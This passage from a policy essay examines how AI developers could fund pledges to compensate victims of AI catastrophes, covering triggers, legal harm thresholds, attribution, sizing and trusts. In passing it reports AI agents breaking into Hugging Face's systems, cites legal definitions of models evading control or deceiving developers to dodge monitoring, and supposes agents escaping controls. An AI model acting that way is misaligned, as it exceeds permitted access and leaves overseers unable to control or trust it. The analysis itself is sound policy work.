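Every condition in the pandemic bonds protected investors from paying for a minor outbreak, but each also made the bonds less likely to pay for a serious one. If a payout requires four independent conditions, and a real disaster has a 90 percent chance of meeting each, about a third of such disasters will not trigger a payout.

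An AI trigger would have more basis risk than a hurricane trigger. Scientists have long records that relate a storm's pressure to the damage it does, and public agencies measure the pressure. AI Frontiers suggests measuring whether an AI has gained access to resources above some threshold without human direction. But an agent could do far more harm by getting into one water-treatment plant and poisoning a city than by getting into 10,000 computers. The developer may also hold the only complete record of what the agent did.

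Counting deaths or destroyed property comes closer to measuring the harm the pledge is meant to cover, and it uses records that the developer does not control. But it takes longer and does not show whether the developer's model was responsible.

### Thresholds that legislators have already written

A developer could borrow its definition of harm from existing AI laws and bills. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, California's 2025 law on reporting AI risks. New York first passed a different definition, then adopted California's almost word for word when it amended the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*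 (2026).

| Law or bill | Harm to people | Harm to property | What else must be true | Period for counting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion damaged or lost, ignoring falls in share prices | The model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control | A single incident |
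| ARCH Act | 100 or more killed, or 500 or more substantially injured or made ill | More than $1 billion damaged | An AI model caused the harm; significant disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, with no minimum number | A single event or 12 months for deaths and injuries, 12 months for property |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damages | The risk is foreseeable and imminent, and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | Not reported |

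The figures are political compromises. A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 gives the original RAISE threshold as 100 or more. Both states later settled on more than 50. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company took its threshold directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. Anthropic's draft bill may no longer reflect everything the company wants, because its chief executive published a newer outline for legislation on 30 November 2026, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

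The ARCH Act would miss some disasters that meet the threshold in California's SB 53, although it sounds stricter on developers because it covers smaller harms spread over a year. If a cyberattack killed 90 people and seriously injured 400, SB 53 would count 490 victims, nearly ten times its minimum. The ARCH Act counts deaths and injuries separately, and neither number would be high enough. The attack would qualify only if it also disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of damage.

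None of these definitions was written to decide when a developer should pay out money it has pledged. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a "foreseeable and material risk", which suits laws about what developers should prepare for. In a pledge, the word "foreseeable" would let a developer keep its money if its model killed thousands of people in a way nobody had expected. A pledge that uses the numbers in these definitions should omit that word and refer to harm that has happened.

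A large developer could pay a $1 billion claim from its own funds, so a pledge meant only to cover what the developer couldn't pay could have a much higher threshold. If the pledge is also meant to encourage care, a lower threshold helps, because the developer then stands to lose more in disasters it could afford to pay for.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach would count

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody reported any deaths or injuries. In November, the law firm Baker Botts found no widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion in the incidents that leading AI companies had recently disclosed (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

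The breach probably matches two descriptions of dangerous behaviour in SB 53 and the RAISE Act: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. But it falls far short of 50 victims or $1 billion of damage, so it would not meet either law's full definition. It also fails the ARCH Act's tests for deaths, injuries and property. A lawyer could argue that the clause on critical infrastructure applies, since it has no minimum number and many companies rely on Hugging Face. But the clause requires significant disruption, which a break-in does not necessarily cause.

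Both state laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", some of which can occur without harming anyone. One kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether this clause applies depends on how the agents behaved towards OpenAI, not on the damage to Hugging Face. The clause excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

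Anthropic's draft matches the breach most clearly. Cimino said it requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which the agents did. But the government could block the model only if a court found an imminent risk of much greater harm. thezvi's argument that the breach "would not trigger anything" without $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths is right about the harm thresholds but overlooks the reporting rule, which Cimino describes in the same post.

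A pledge that paid out only for catastrophic harm would rightly have paid nothing here either. If any unauthorised access to another company's systems were enough to trigger payment, the pledge would have released the whole sum with almost nobody to compensate. A smaller charge for near misses would suit such an event better.

### When it is hard to say whose model did it

A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is more to blame than the company that built it, but he probably can't pay. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. They argue that AI companies should likewise stay responsible when others misuse their systems.

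Under this rule, a careful developer does not pay for an attack it could not reasonably have stopped. Victims have to wait while experts argue about whether the security was adequate, and they may get nothing. A pledge could instead pay whenever the model materially contributed to the harm, however good the security was. This would do more for victims, and it would still reward good security, because fewer attacks would succeed and the developer would pay less often.

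Even without a test of security, the contract has to specify how much an AI must have helped a terrorist before the developer pays. SB 53 excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in substantially similar form. Under a similar exclusion, the developer wouldn't have to pay just because the terrorist asked a chatbot for facts in a school textbook. But the developer could abuse the exclusion by finding each step of the terrorist's plan in a different obscure paper. Whoever decides the claim should compare the AI's help as a whole with what the terrorist could realistically have put together without it.

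Open-weight models make this harder because anyone can download the model's parameters, alter them, and run the model on their own computer. The developer can't withdraw the model and probably has no record of its use. The ARCH Act holds a developer responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from a released model, or from models derived from it, for five years after release. A pledge that followed this rule would have to keep the money locked up for five years, even if the developer went out of business in the second. It would not cover harm after the fifth year, although people could still be using the model.

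If someone has modified the model, whether the original developer's pledge should pay depends partly on where the dangerous ability came from. If a user removed the safety training from a model that could already attack power grids, the pledge should pay, because the developer supplied the ability. The case against the developer would be much weaker if the user had spent months training a harmless model to do this. Investigators may have to test both the original and the modified model to find out which happened, and they can do that only if someone recovers the modified one.

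An attacker could also use one company's model to find a weakness, another's to write the code and a third's to run the attack. If each pledge required its own developer's model to be the main cause, none of them might pay. If a material contribution were enough, each would pay out $20 billion, for a total of $60 billion. If the damage came to $30 billion, the trustees could pay the victims in full and return the rest, and the developers could settle their shares afterwards. Victims would get money sooner than if they had to wait for the developers to agree on those shares, but this works only if the three contracts have compatible terms.

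Harm that accumulates slowly may never meet a trigger. Suppose a widely used model gives bad medical advice that kills three people a week, or 156 a year. California and New York require a "single incident" with more than 50 victims, which might never occur. The ARCH Act counts deaths over 12 months, so the total would reach its threshold of 100 in the 34th week. But advice that killed eight people a month would never reach that threshold, because the 12-month total would stay at 96.

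Counting these deaths would be difficult. AI Frontiers reports that in November 2025 seven families sued AI developers, alleging that their chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. A court can examine one person's conversations and medical history to decide whether a chatbot caused the death. To count 100 deaths, a trustee would need 100 such findings or would have to accept a statistical estimate of how many people would have died without the chatbot. A contract covering slow harm should specify which studies or statistics the trustee will accept.

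Fraud that takes small sums from many people may also fall outside these definitions. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises the draft bill for leaving out AI-powered fraud. SB 53 does cover theft by false pretence, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the losses come from one incident. A million scams costing victims $2,000 each would total $2 billion but probably not count under SB 53. Under the ARCH Act, the losses could be added up over a year, but its property test refers only to "damage to property", and a developer could argue that stealing money does not damage it.

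### Freezing the money before deciding who pays

A contract can use a fast trigger followed by an accurate one. AI Frontiers proposes that a measured event move the funds into escrow, where neither side can use them, and that the final payment follow once a court confirms liability.

In the hospital case, the first stage might require public health officials to confirm more than 50 deaths after a computer failure, and an outside investigator to find credible signs that an AI agent was involved. The trustee would then freeze the $20 billion, so the developer could not withdraw it even if the commitment was about to expire. In the second stage, a court or panel would decide whether the developer's model was responsible. The trustee would pay the victims if it was, or return the money to the developer if it was not.

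The first stage can be easy to meet because a mistake is reversible. Mistakenly freezing money that is already in a trust only delays the developer's access to it. A mistaken freeze would be far more expensive if the developer were still using the pledged cash. For example, if locking up $20 billion costs $1 billion a year in lost returns, a three-year freeze would cost $3 billion.

This is one reason not to copy the test that Anthropic drafted for halting a model. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the government would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer. A trustee who only wants to hold money in place shouldn't have to meet that test, even if it is appropriate for shutting down a business's main product.

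The second stage should require that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer is legally liable. If liability were required, a developer that expected to win in court would have less reason to take care. AI Frontiers' version has this weakness because it requires a finding of liability.

The contract also has to specify what happens to the money if nobody reaches a decision. If it goes automatically to either the developer or the victims after three years, that side will try to delay the case. The contract could let the panel extend the deadline when it finds that either side has been stalling. It could also release a small part of the money at the first stage, perhaps 5 percent, or $1 billion, to cover medical care and emergency repairs. The developer would not get that part back, even if later cleared by the panel.

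Two stages reduce the damage from false alarms, but they don't help when the first stage misses a disaster. A second decision in the pandemic bonds would not have helped the victims of the Ebola outbreak. A finding that the model caused a qualifying harm should therefore be enough to release the money, even if the money was never frozen in response to a measurement.

### Giving the developer a reason to tell the truth

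A trigger can reward a developer for hiding evidence. Deaths are hard to conceal, but the evidence linking them to a particular model may exist only in the developer's logs. If reporting that evidence will cost the developer $20 billion, its managers have a strong reason to delete the logs or avoid looking at them.

Suppose outsiders have a 40 percent chance of tracing a disaster to the developer without its help. Reporting the disaster would cost the developer $20 billion, while staying silent would cost it an expected $8 billion. To remove the financial advantage of silence, the contract would have to charge a developer caught hiding evidence another $30 billion, since 40 percent of $50 billion is $20 billion. If outsiders had a 90 percent chance of tracing the disaster, an extra $2.2 billion would be enough. Better outside monitoring is therefore more practical than an enormous penalty,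 which the developer might be unable to pay.

The fines in existing laws are far too small to do this. New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation, as California does, and at $3 million for later ones. Anthropic proposes penalties that increase with a company's global revenue, which would at least matter to a large developer.

Reporting duties are still useful because they create a record and a deadline. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours after determining that one has happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The RAISE Act's wording is better for a pledge because a developer can't delay the deadline by refusing to reach a conclusion. Both laws require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

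Neither deadline helps if the developer doesn't know what its model has done. According to OpenAI's later account, Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. A pledge should therefore let victims and other outsiders start an investigation. Both states already plan to accept incident reports from the public.

These reports are exempt from public records laws, so victims and trustees may never see them. A pledge could require the developer to send the trustee a copy of every report it makes to a state, under the same confidentiality. It could also require the developer to store its logs with an independent custodian as it creates them. If the logs for the relevant period were missing, the panel would presume that the model was responsible unless the developer proved otherwise. This presumption removes most of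 the benefit of deleting logs and gives a careful developer a reason to keep good records, which Kierans and colleagues argue can reduce its liability exposure.

Employees may know about a problem before outsiders do. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities. An engineer who finds evidence of such a danger while fixing something else may fall outside that group and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The pledge could extend the same protection to all employees and contractors and let them report directly to the trustee.

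## Setting the amount when there is no record of losses

It is easier to choose the size of a pledge when more is known about the loss. When a mine closes, an engineer can measure the pit and the waste heaps and estimate what it will cost to fill, cover and replant them. This work will almost certainly have to be done, so the regulator mainly needs to know its price. In a model by Aghakazemjourabbaf and Insley (2020), the regulator resets the mine's cash deposit in every period so that it would pay for the whole clean-up if the mine closed immediately.

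Regulators can still set the wrong amount. *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) reports that some mine bonds were so small that companies found it cheaper to forfeit the bond than to restore the site. But those regulators could have found out what the right amount was.

Nobody knows how much damage hurricanes will do next year, but insurers can estimate the probability of each size of loss because they have long records of past storms and know what buildings cost to repair. Their catastrophe models make these estimates by simulating tens of thousands of possible events. A government that wants enough cover for all but the worst 1 percent of years can use the estimates to set the amount.

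There is no record of losses from AI catastrophes and no accepted model for estimating them. *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* (Perrings) points out that when an activity has no precedent, there are no observations from which to build a probability distribution. Waiting for claims to accumulate may not help much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so a model fitted to past losses will describe systems that developers have already replaced.

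### How little a clean record proves

Suppose five frontier developers operate for four years without causing a catastrophe. That makes 20 developer-years with no event, which sounds reassuring.

If the chance of a catastrophe is p in each developer-year, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none in n developer-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 3/n. With 20 developer-years, the bound is about 15 percent a year for each developer (13.9 percent without the approximation).

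The true risk may be far lower than 15 percent, but the clean record can't show that. If the risk were 15 percent, the five developers would cause at least one catastrophe in more than half of all years. They would need 60 years without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to 1 percent, and 600 years to bring it down to 0.1 percent.

The record also does little to separate safe developers from dangerous ones. The chance of 20 developer-years without a catastrophe is 98 percent if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, and still 82 percent if it is 1 percent. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 55 percent. But if a catastrophe would cause a $200 billion loss, the expected loss is $200 million a year at the lower rate and $2 billion at the higher one.

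Even this calculation infers too much from the record, because it treats all 20 developer-years as trials of the same thing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues describe as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. The years before any model could do this are poor evidence about the years after. If only the latest year is relevant, there are five developer-years and the upper bound rises to 45 percent. The 3/n shortcut gives 60 percent, but it is inaccurate when n is this small. Developers also train their models in similar ways, so an unforeseen flaw could affect several of them at once. Five developers may therefore provide less evidence than five independent trials.

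Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they provide more data. If agents broke out of their developers' controls 20 times a year, and one such escape in a thousand led to a catastrophe, the industry's yearly risk would be about 2 percent. Nobody knows the real fraction, but a rising number of escapes would still be a good reason to increase the pledge.

### Why the average depends on the largest loss

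The expected loss depends on a catastrophe's size as well as its probability, and catastrophes vary enormously in size. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, offers Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic as comparisons. Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 0.1 percent, the expected loss would be $125 million a year for one the size of Katrina and $16 billion a year for one the size of the pandemic.

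A loss distribution is heavy-tailed when very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In the table below, a $10 billion loss always has a 1 percent chance each year. The rows differ in how quickly the probability falls as losses get larger, and the columns differ in the largest loss included in the calculation.

| Each tenfold larger loss is | Expected yearly loss, counting losses up to $10 billion | Up to $100 billion | Up to $1 trillion | Up to $10 trillion |
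| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times less likely | $100 million | $110 million | $111 million | $111 million |
| 10 times less likely | $100 million | $200 million | $300 million | $400 million |
| 5 times less likely | $100 million | $300 million | $700 million | $1,500 million |

In the top row, the expected loss hardly changes after the second column, so a mistake about the worst case has little effect on it. In the bottom row, each new column more than doubles the expected loss. More than half of the $1.5 billion comes from the $10 trillion loss. That loss has a 0.008 percent chance of happening each year, or once in 12,500 years on average, and no record could be long enough to check that probability.

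Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x^−α. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The three rows correspond roughly to an α of 2, 1 and 0.7. When α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite unless losses have an upper limit, in which case the average depends largely on where that limit is set.

A pledge is easier to price than the catastrophe because it has a maximum. Suppose the developer pledges $20 billion, and the trustee pays for harm up to that limit. In the bottom row, the expected payout is $140 million a year if the largest possible loss is $100 billion, and $150 million if it is $10 trillion. Disagreement about the tail therefore matters mostly to the victims, who bear losses above the limit. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends capping developers'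 liability, partly on the argument that insurers would otherwise have to charge prohibitive premiums.

### Why insurers charge extra for not knowing

Even with a cap on its payout, an insurer has to estimate how likely it is to pay. Suppose two developers each want $20 billion of cover. The insurer knows that one has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. For the other, it thinks 0.1 percent and 1.9 percent are equally likely. The expected payout is $200 million a year in both cases, but insurers usually charge more for the second, a practice known as pricing for ambiguity.

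Insurers have good reason to charge more when they are unsure of the odds. If an insurer knows the odds, bad luck on one policy tends to even out over many policies and years. But if it has misjudged them, it repeats the mistake on every similar policy, and selling more makes the problem worse. Buyers of catastrophe bonds also expect to earn more than the average loss.

Competition creates another problem, called the winner's curse. If several insurers estimate a risk and the cheapest quote wins the business, the winner is likely to have underestimated the risk. Trout suggests that insurers add a charge for uncertainty to protect themselves. He thinks the same curse favours overconfident developers.

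The prices of ordinary environmental bonds are a poor guide to what an AI developer would pay. Boyd, writing for the research institute Resources for the Future in 2001, found that these bonds typically cost 1 to 3 percent of their face value a year. At those rates, a $20 billion bond would cost a developer $200 million to $600 million a year. But a bond seller usually pays only if the company can't, so it bases the price mainly on the company's chance of going bankrupt. An AI catastrophe might create the claim and bankrupt the developer at the same time. The bond seller would then have to price the risk of the catastrophe itself, with as little information as an insurer has.

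Boyd also distinguishes between known duties, such as covering and replanting a landfill when it closes, which suit bonds, and uncertain harm, such as the landfill later contaminating the groundwater, which suits insurance. The mining precedent fits AI badly because a pledge against AI catastrophe takes the form of a bond but covers uncertain harm.

### Ways to choose a figure

A designer could start from the worst plausible loss, as American rules for space launches do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, calculates the largest loss to outsiders that has at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening, according to eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*. The launch company must show that it could pay that amount, usually by buying insurance.

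Few rocket accidents have injured bystanders, but engineers can simulate where the debris from an explosion would fall and count the people living there. AI developers have no comparable way to estimate harm. The estimate would also depend heavily on the probability threshold. In the bottom row of the table above, the largest loss with at least a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance is $100 billion. With a threshold of one in ten thousand, it is $1 trillion. The threshold used for rocket launches would include even the $10 trillion loss.

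The launch rules cap the calculated amount of cover for outsiders at $500 million or the most the world market offers at a reasonable cost, whichever is lower. An industry committee says in FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024) that the required amounts are often around $100 million, and it calls $300 million to $400 million unreasonable. A similar market limit on AI developers' pledges would defeat their purpose, because the main reason to want pledges is the shortage of insurance.

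Another option is to ask experts, but most existing estimates are for the wrong event. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing an extinction-level event, and a tenth gave 25 percent or more. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, and turning these answers into a pledge amount would also require further assumptions. A 5 percent chance spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.26 percent a year, but over a century it is about 0.05 percent. The estimate also covers the whole industry, so someone would have to divide it among developers.

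A more useful survey would ask for the yearly chance that one developer's model causes more than, say, $100 billion of damage. The designer would still have to decide how to combine the answers. If five experts say 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, the median is 0.1 percent and the mean is about 2.2 percent. The expected cost of a $20 billion pledge is then $20 million a year using the median and about $450 million using the mean, with $400 million of the latter due to the highest estimate. Some proposals for charging developers in advance depend on surveys like this.

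A catastrophe scenario is an estimate of what a particular disaster would cost, and it doesn't require a probability. If an AI agent shut down 100,000 businesses for ten days, and each lost $50,000 a day, the damage would be $50 billion. Someone who thinks repairs would take 20 days would get $100 billion. That disagreement is easier to settle than one over a single total, because people can look for evidence about repair times.

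The main weakness of a scenario is that it covers only what its writers thought of. They also have to decide how far to follow the losses. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it caused an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. A pledge based on direct damage would be a small fraction of one based on the wider loss. Trout and colleagues want insurers, risk modellers and regulators to develop formal AI scenarios, which could provide a common starting point. Nuclear insurers have long modelled how an accident could unfold, because there are too few past accidents to estimate the risk from. But nuclear engineers can test how often a valve or pump fails, and nobody has equivalent failure rates for a frontier model.

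A formula based on company size is much simpler. Friedman proposes that developers share the unpaid damages from a catastrophe according to their riskiness, which he would estimate from the computing power they use, the number of parameters in their models and their revenue from AI. The same measures could set the size of a pledge. Auditors can check them, and the pledge would grow with the company without a new negotiation.

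Revenue measures how widely people use a company's products more than how dangerous the products are. A developer that had trained a dangerous model but not yet sold access to it would pledge nothing. Computing is a better measure in this case because a developer needs computing before it has any customers. But better methods can make a smaller model as dangerous as an older, larger one, which Friedman acknowledges is a weakness of fixed parameter thresholds. Safety tests also use computing, so a formula that counted them would discourage testing.

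The percentage in the formula would still be arbitrary, because nothing about AI risk makes 10 percent a better choice than 5 or 50. Anthropic's revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so a 10 percent pledge would be about $6.8 billion, or around a twentieth of the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

Finally, a designer could ask how much the developer can bear. Trout thinks that a liability cap far above $200 billion would probably reduce how much developers do without making them more careful, because they can usefully spend only a limited amount on preventing very rare disasters. This is his judgement, not a measurement. In the earlier hypothetical, a $1 billion precaution that cut the yearly risk by half a percentage point was worthwhile for a developer with $200 billion at stake. If the same precaution cut the risk by only 0.05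 points, the developer would need $2 trillion at stake to justify it. So the amount that encourages care depends on how well the available precautions work, which is also uncertain.

What a company can afford has no connection with how much harm it might do, so it should limit the pledge but not determine the target. Published scenarios are probably the best source for the target, since outsiders can challenge each assumption. The amount could then rise or fall with the developer's revenue or computing between reviews. If the target is $100 billion and the developer can bear only $20 billion, the contract should state the $80 billion gap so nobody mistakes the pledge for full cover.

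### Starting at the worst case and refunding the difference

In 1990 the ecological economists Costanza and Perrings, in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed a way to set the amount before anyone knows the risk. A company that wants to do something with unknown environmental effects would deposit enough to pay for the worst damage it might cause. It would get money back as evidence showed the danger was smaller than assumed.

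Under Costanza and Cornwell's proposal, the company pays for known damage as it occurs. For uncertain damage, it posts a bond equal to the current best estimate of the largest possible harm, which is held in an interest-earning escrow account. If the company can show that the worst case hasn't happened, or would be less serious than previously thought, it gets back part of the bond with interest. If there is damage, the bond pays for repairs and possibly for compensation. A court-like body settles disputes over refunds using independent scientific evidence, and the company has the burden of proof.

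The most important effect of a refundable bond is to shift the burden of proof to the company. Under ordinary liability, victims have to show that a product was dangerous. *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* (Perrings, 1989) argues that companies have little incentive to look for hidden harms like those of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. With a refundable bond, a company loses money by staying ignorant of such harms, so it has a reason to pay for research.

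Suppose reviewers decide that a new AI model could do $20 billion of harm at worst. The developer deposits that amount and then builds a safeguard that blocks the most damaging attack in the reviewers' scenarios. Outside testers confirm that the safeguard works, and the reviewers reduce their worst case to $12 billion and refund $8 billion. If locked money costs the developer eight cents per dollar a year, getting the refund a year earlier saves it $640 million, so it would be willing to spend almost that much on the safeguard and the tests. The saving also gives the developer a reason to exaggerate the results, so the reviewers should choose the testers.

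For AI, refunds should depend on tests and safeguards, not on how long the developer has gone without a disaster. If a developer got back a tenth of its bond after each year without a disaster, it would have the whole amount back within ten years, even though ten such years would be little evidence that the risk is low. A full refund makes sense once the developer has withdrawn the model and the deadline for claims has passed, because that model can no longer lead to a claim.

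Evidence about an AI model is also harder to interpret than evidence about a chemical in a river. Even if skilled testers can't get a model to help with a weapon, another user may find a way later. The reviewers might therefore refund only part of the money when a model passes a test, and require the developer to return the refund if someone gets past the safeguards afterward.

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991; published in a journal in 1993) examined three obstacles to such bonds: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. It drew on research about employers who might ask workers to post a bond that they would forfeit if caught shirking.

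Moral hazard can affect whoever holds the bond. An employer who can keep a worker's deposit has a reason to accuse an honest worker of shirking, and a government agency that could keep a developer's $20 billion would face the same temptation. Paying forfeited money to victims, and having someone with no claim to it decide whether the bond is forfeited, would largely remove this problem.

A company faces a liquidity constraint when it can't raise the cash for an activity, even one that is worth its risks. Costanza and Cornwell accept that their bond would favour large businesses, and say this is the desired effect because a company that can't pay for the harm shouldn't pass the cost to the public. Small companies could form associations to post a joint bond or switch to safer activities. This answer is reasonable for a dangerous chemical with safer substitutes. It is weaker if a small AI developer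 has a better safety record than its rivals but, unlike them, can't raise the cash, because its customers would then move to more dangerous companies.

Courts may refuse to enforce a contractual payment that they regard as a penalty. A developer that had to forfeit $20 billion for $2 billion of harm could argue that the forfeiture is a penalty. A bond that pays only for the actual damage is legally safer, but gives the developer less reason to prevent smaller disasters.

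Boyd cites the three economists' work as a theoretical reason to doubt that financial markets will supply such bonds cheaply, but thinks experience suggests they will. Before a 1990 American law required shipowners to show that they could pay for oil spills, some in the industry predicted that maritime trade would stop. The worst-case estimate of the cost was $450 million a year, but by 1996 shipowners were paying $70 million in premiums. Boyd found no case in which such requirements had bankrupted a whole industry, though coal companies had trouble finding bonds in the 1980s and often had to provide large amounts of collateral.

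This record should make people sceptical when developers claim that any pledge would ruin them. But the law limited a shipowner's liability, and insurers had seen many oil spills. Liability for AI catastrophes has no such limit, and insurers have no similar experience with them, so markets might not respond as well as they did for ships.

### The yearly cost of locked money

Suppose a developer whose investors expect a return of 12 percent a year places $10 billion in a trust that earns 4 percent. The developer gives up the eight-point difference, or $800 million a year. In general, the annual cost is A(k − r), where A is the amount locked up, k is the company's cost of capital and r is the return on the trust. At the same rates, a $100 billion deposit would cost $8 billion a year.

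A safe developer also pays this $800 million a year. A developer with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing the $10 billion would expect to forfeit another $100 million a year, so halving its risk would reduce its total yearly cost only from $900 million to $850 million. Refunds for better safety strengthen the incentive to reduce risk because they also save the developer part of the $800 million.

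Costanza and Cornwell expected the cost of locked money to be minimal on average, since the deposit earns interest and the bank or government holding it can still use it. They have a point about society as a whole, because someone else can borrow the money to build a factory. Society loses only the extra value that the developer would have created with it, which could even be negative if the developer would have spent it on a reckless race with its competitors.

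The cost to shareholders may also be lower than $800 million. They expect 12 percent because AI is a risky business, and they might accept a lower return on company money held in government bonds. If they accepted 6 percent on the money in trust, the cost would fall to $200 million. But the trust is riskier for them than ordinary government bonds, because they could lose the money in a catastrophe. A developer that is short of cash may also have to cancel a profitable project to make the deposit, in which case the real cost is the lost profit.

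One way to avoid the cost is to collect the money only after harm occurs. *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?* (Smith, 2022) describes a bond that a company pays only if its activities lead to a specified harm within a set time, without anyone having to prove fault. The developer could keep using its money in the meantime, but it might have spent the money by the time the harm occurs, so someone would need to guarantee the payment.

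### Changing the amount with each model

The right amount may change from one model to the next. A new model may be able to carry out attacks that the old one couldn't, and its developer may give it access to more computers or release it to more people. The old model's record is then weak evidence about the new one, and some of the tests that justified a refund may no longer apply.

The launch rules deal with a similar problem by setting the amount in each licence. The FAA normally has 90 days to calculate the maximum loss once it has the information it needs, and it can change the figure if it learns something new before the licensed activity ends. A company can't reduce or cancel its cover early without the agency's approval, according to the eCFR.

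An AI contract could require a review before the developer first uses a new model internally, since a model can do harm before its public release. To keep the developer from avoiding review by calling a major new model a minor update, the contract could require one whenever training used a certain amount of additional computing or tests found a new dangerous ability. It should also require one if the developer gives an existing model new tools, such as the ability to make payments. A yearly review alone would be too slow, because if the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between reviews.

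The developer knows the most about its models, but it shouldn't set the amount itself because it would save $80 million a year for every $1 billion it kept out of the trust. An insurer would have a reason to look for danger, though it might also raise the figure to sell more cover. Costanza and Cornwell suggest that the existing regulator could run the system but see a case for a new, independent agency. For a voluntary pledge, the contract could provide for a standing panel with access to the developer's test results, whose members are paid the same amount whatever figure they choose.

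The panel should publish its method. The launch industry's committee complains that the FAA refused to give it full access to reports from the software behind the FAA's calculations, which made the results hard to check. An AI panel would have to keep some details of possible attacks secret, but it could publish its assumptions about how many people a disaster would affect and how long repairs would take.

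Public scrutiny would also make it harder for developers to push the amount down quietly. The same committee wants the FAA to ignore losses with less than a one-in-a-million chance, arguing that high insurance costs would hold back the industry. AI developers will have the same interest in a higher probability threshold, and the people who would suffer from a rare disaster may not know that anyone is discussing the threshold.

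The contract should also limit how much the panel can demand, because few companies would sign one that didn't. The amount could start at $10 billion, and the panel could add up to $10 billion for each new model, to a maximum of $40 billion. If the panel thought a model needed more than the contract allowed, the developer would have to find other cover for the difference or keep the model out of use. Until the panel decided, the developer could keep using its old model under the old amount but couldn't start using the new one. Delay would cost the developer money, so it would have a reason to hand over its test results promptly.

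## Setting aside the developer's own money

A developer that has agreed to commit $20 billion could hand the cash to a trustee, pay a bank or surety company to guarantee payment, put the money into its own insurance company, or sign a guarantee itself. Victims would probably be paid under any of these arrangements while the developer is solvent. But the arrangements protect victims differently if the developer goes bankrupt, which a catastrophe could easily cause.

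### Who holds the money and what it costs

In an irrevocable trust, the developer gives the cash to a trustee, usually a bank, which must keep it for victims and return only what is left when the commitment ends. In an escrow account, an agent holds the money and releases it under conditions that both sides agreed to in advance. Escrow suits a short wait, such as the time before a sale closes. A trust is safer for a commitment that lasts years, because the developer may still own the money in escrow until the agent releases it, and its other creditors could try to claim it.

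Hiring trustees costs far less than locking up the money. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Trust* (2010), the agreement behind a $20 billion fund for victims of an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, set the trustees' start-up fees at about $1 million and their fixed fees at just under $1 million a year, with lawyers and individual payments charged separately. Locking up the same amount would cost a developer $1.6 billion a year at the eight-point gap in returns used earlier.

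With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the trustee up to $20 billion when it receives certain documents, such as a panel's certificate that the trigger has occurred. If the documents meet the letter's terms, the bank must pay even if the developer insists the panel was wrong. The bank then tries to recover the money from the developer. While the letter is in force, the developer pays a yearly fee (1.5 percent would be $300 million) and can keep using its cash unless the bank demands collateral.

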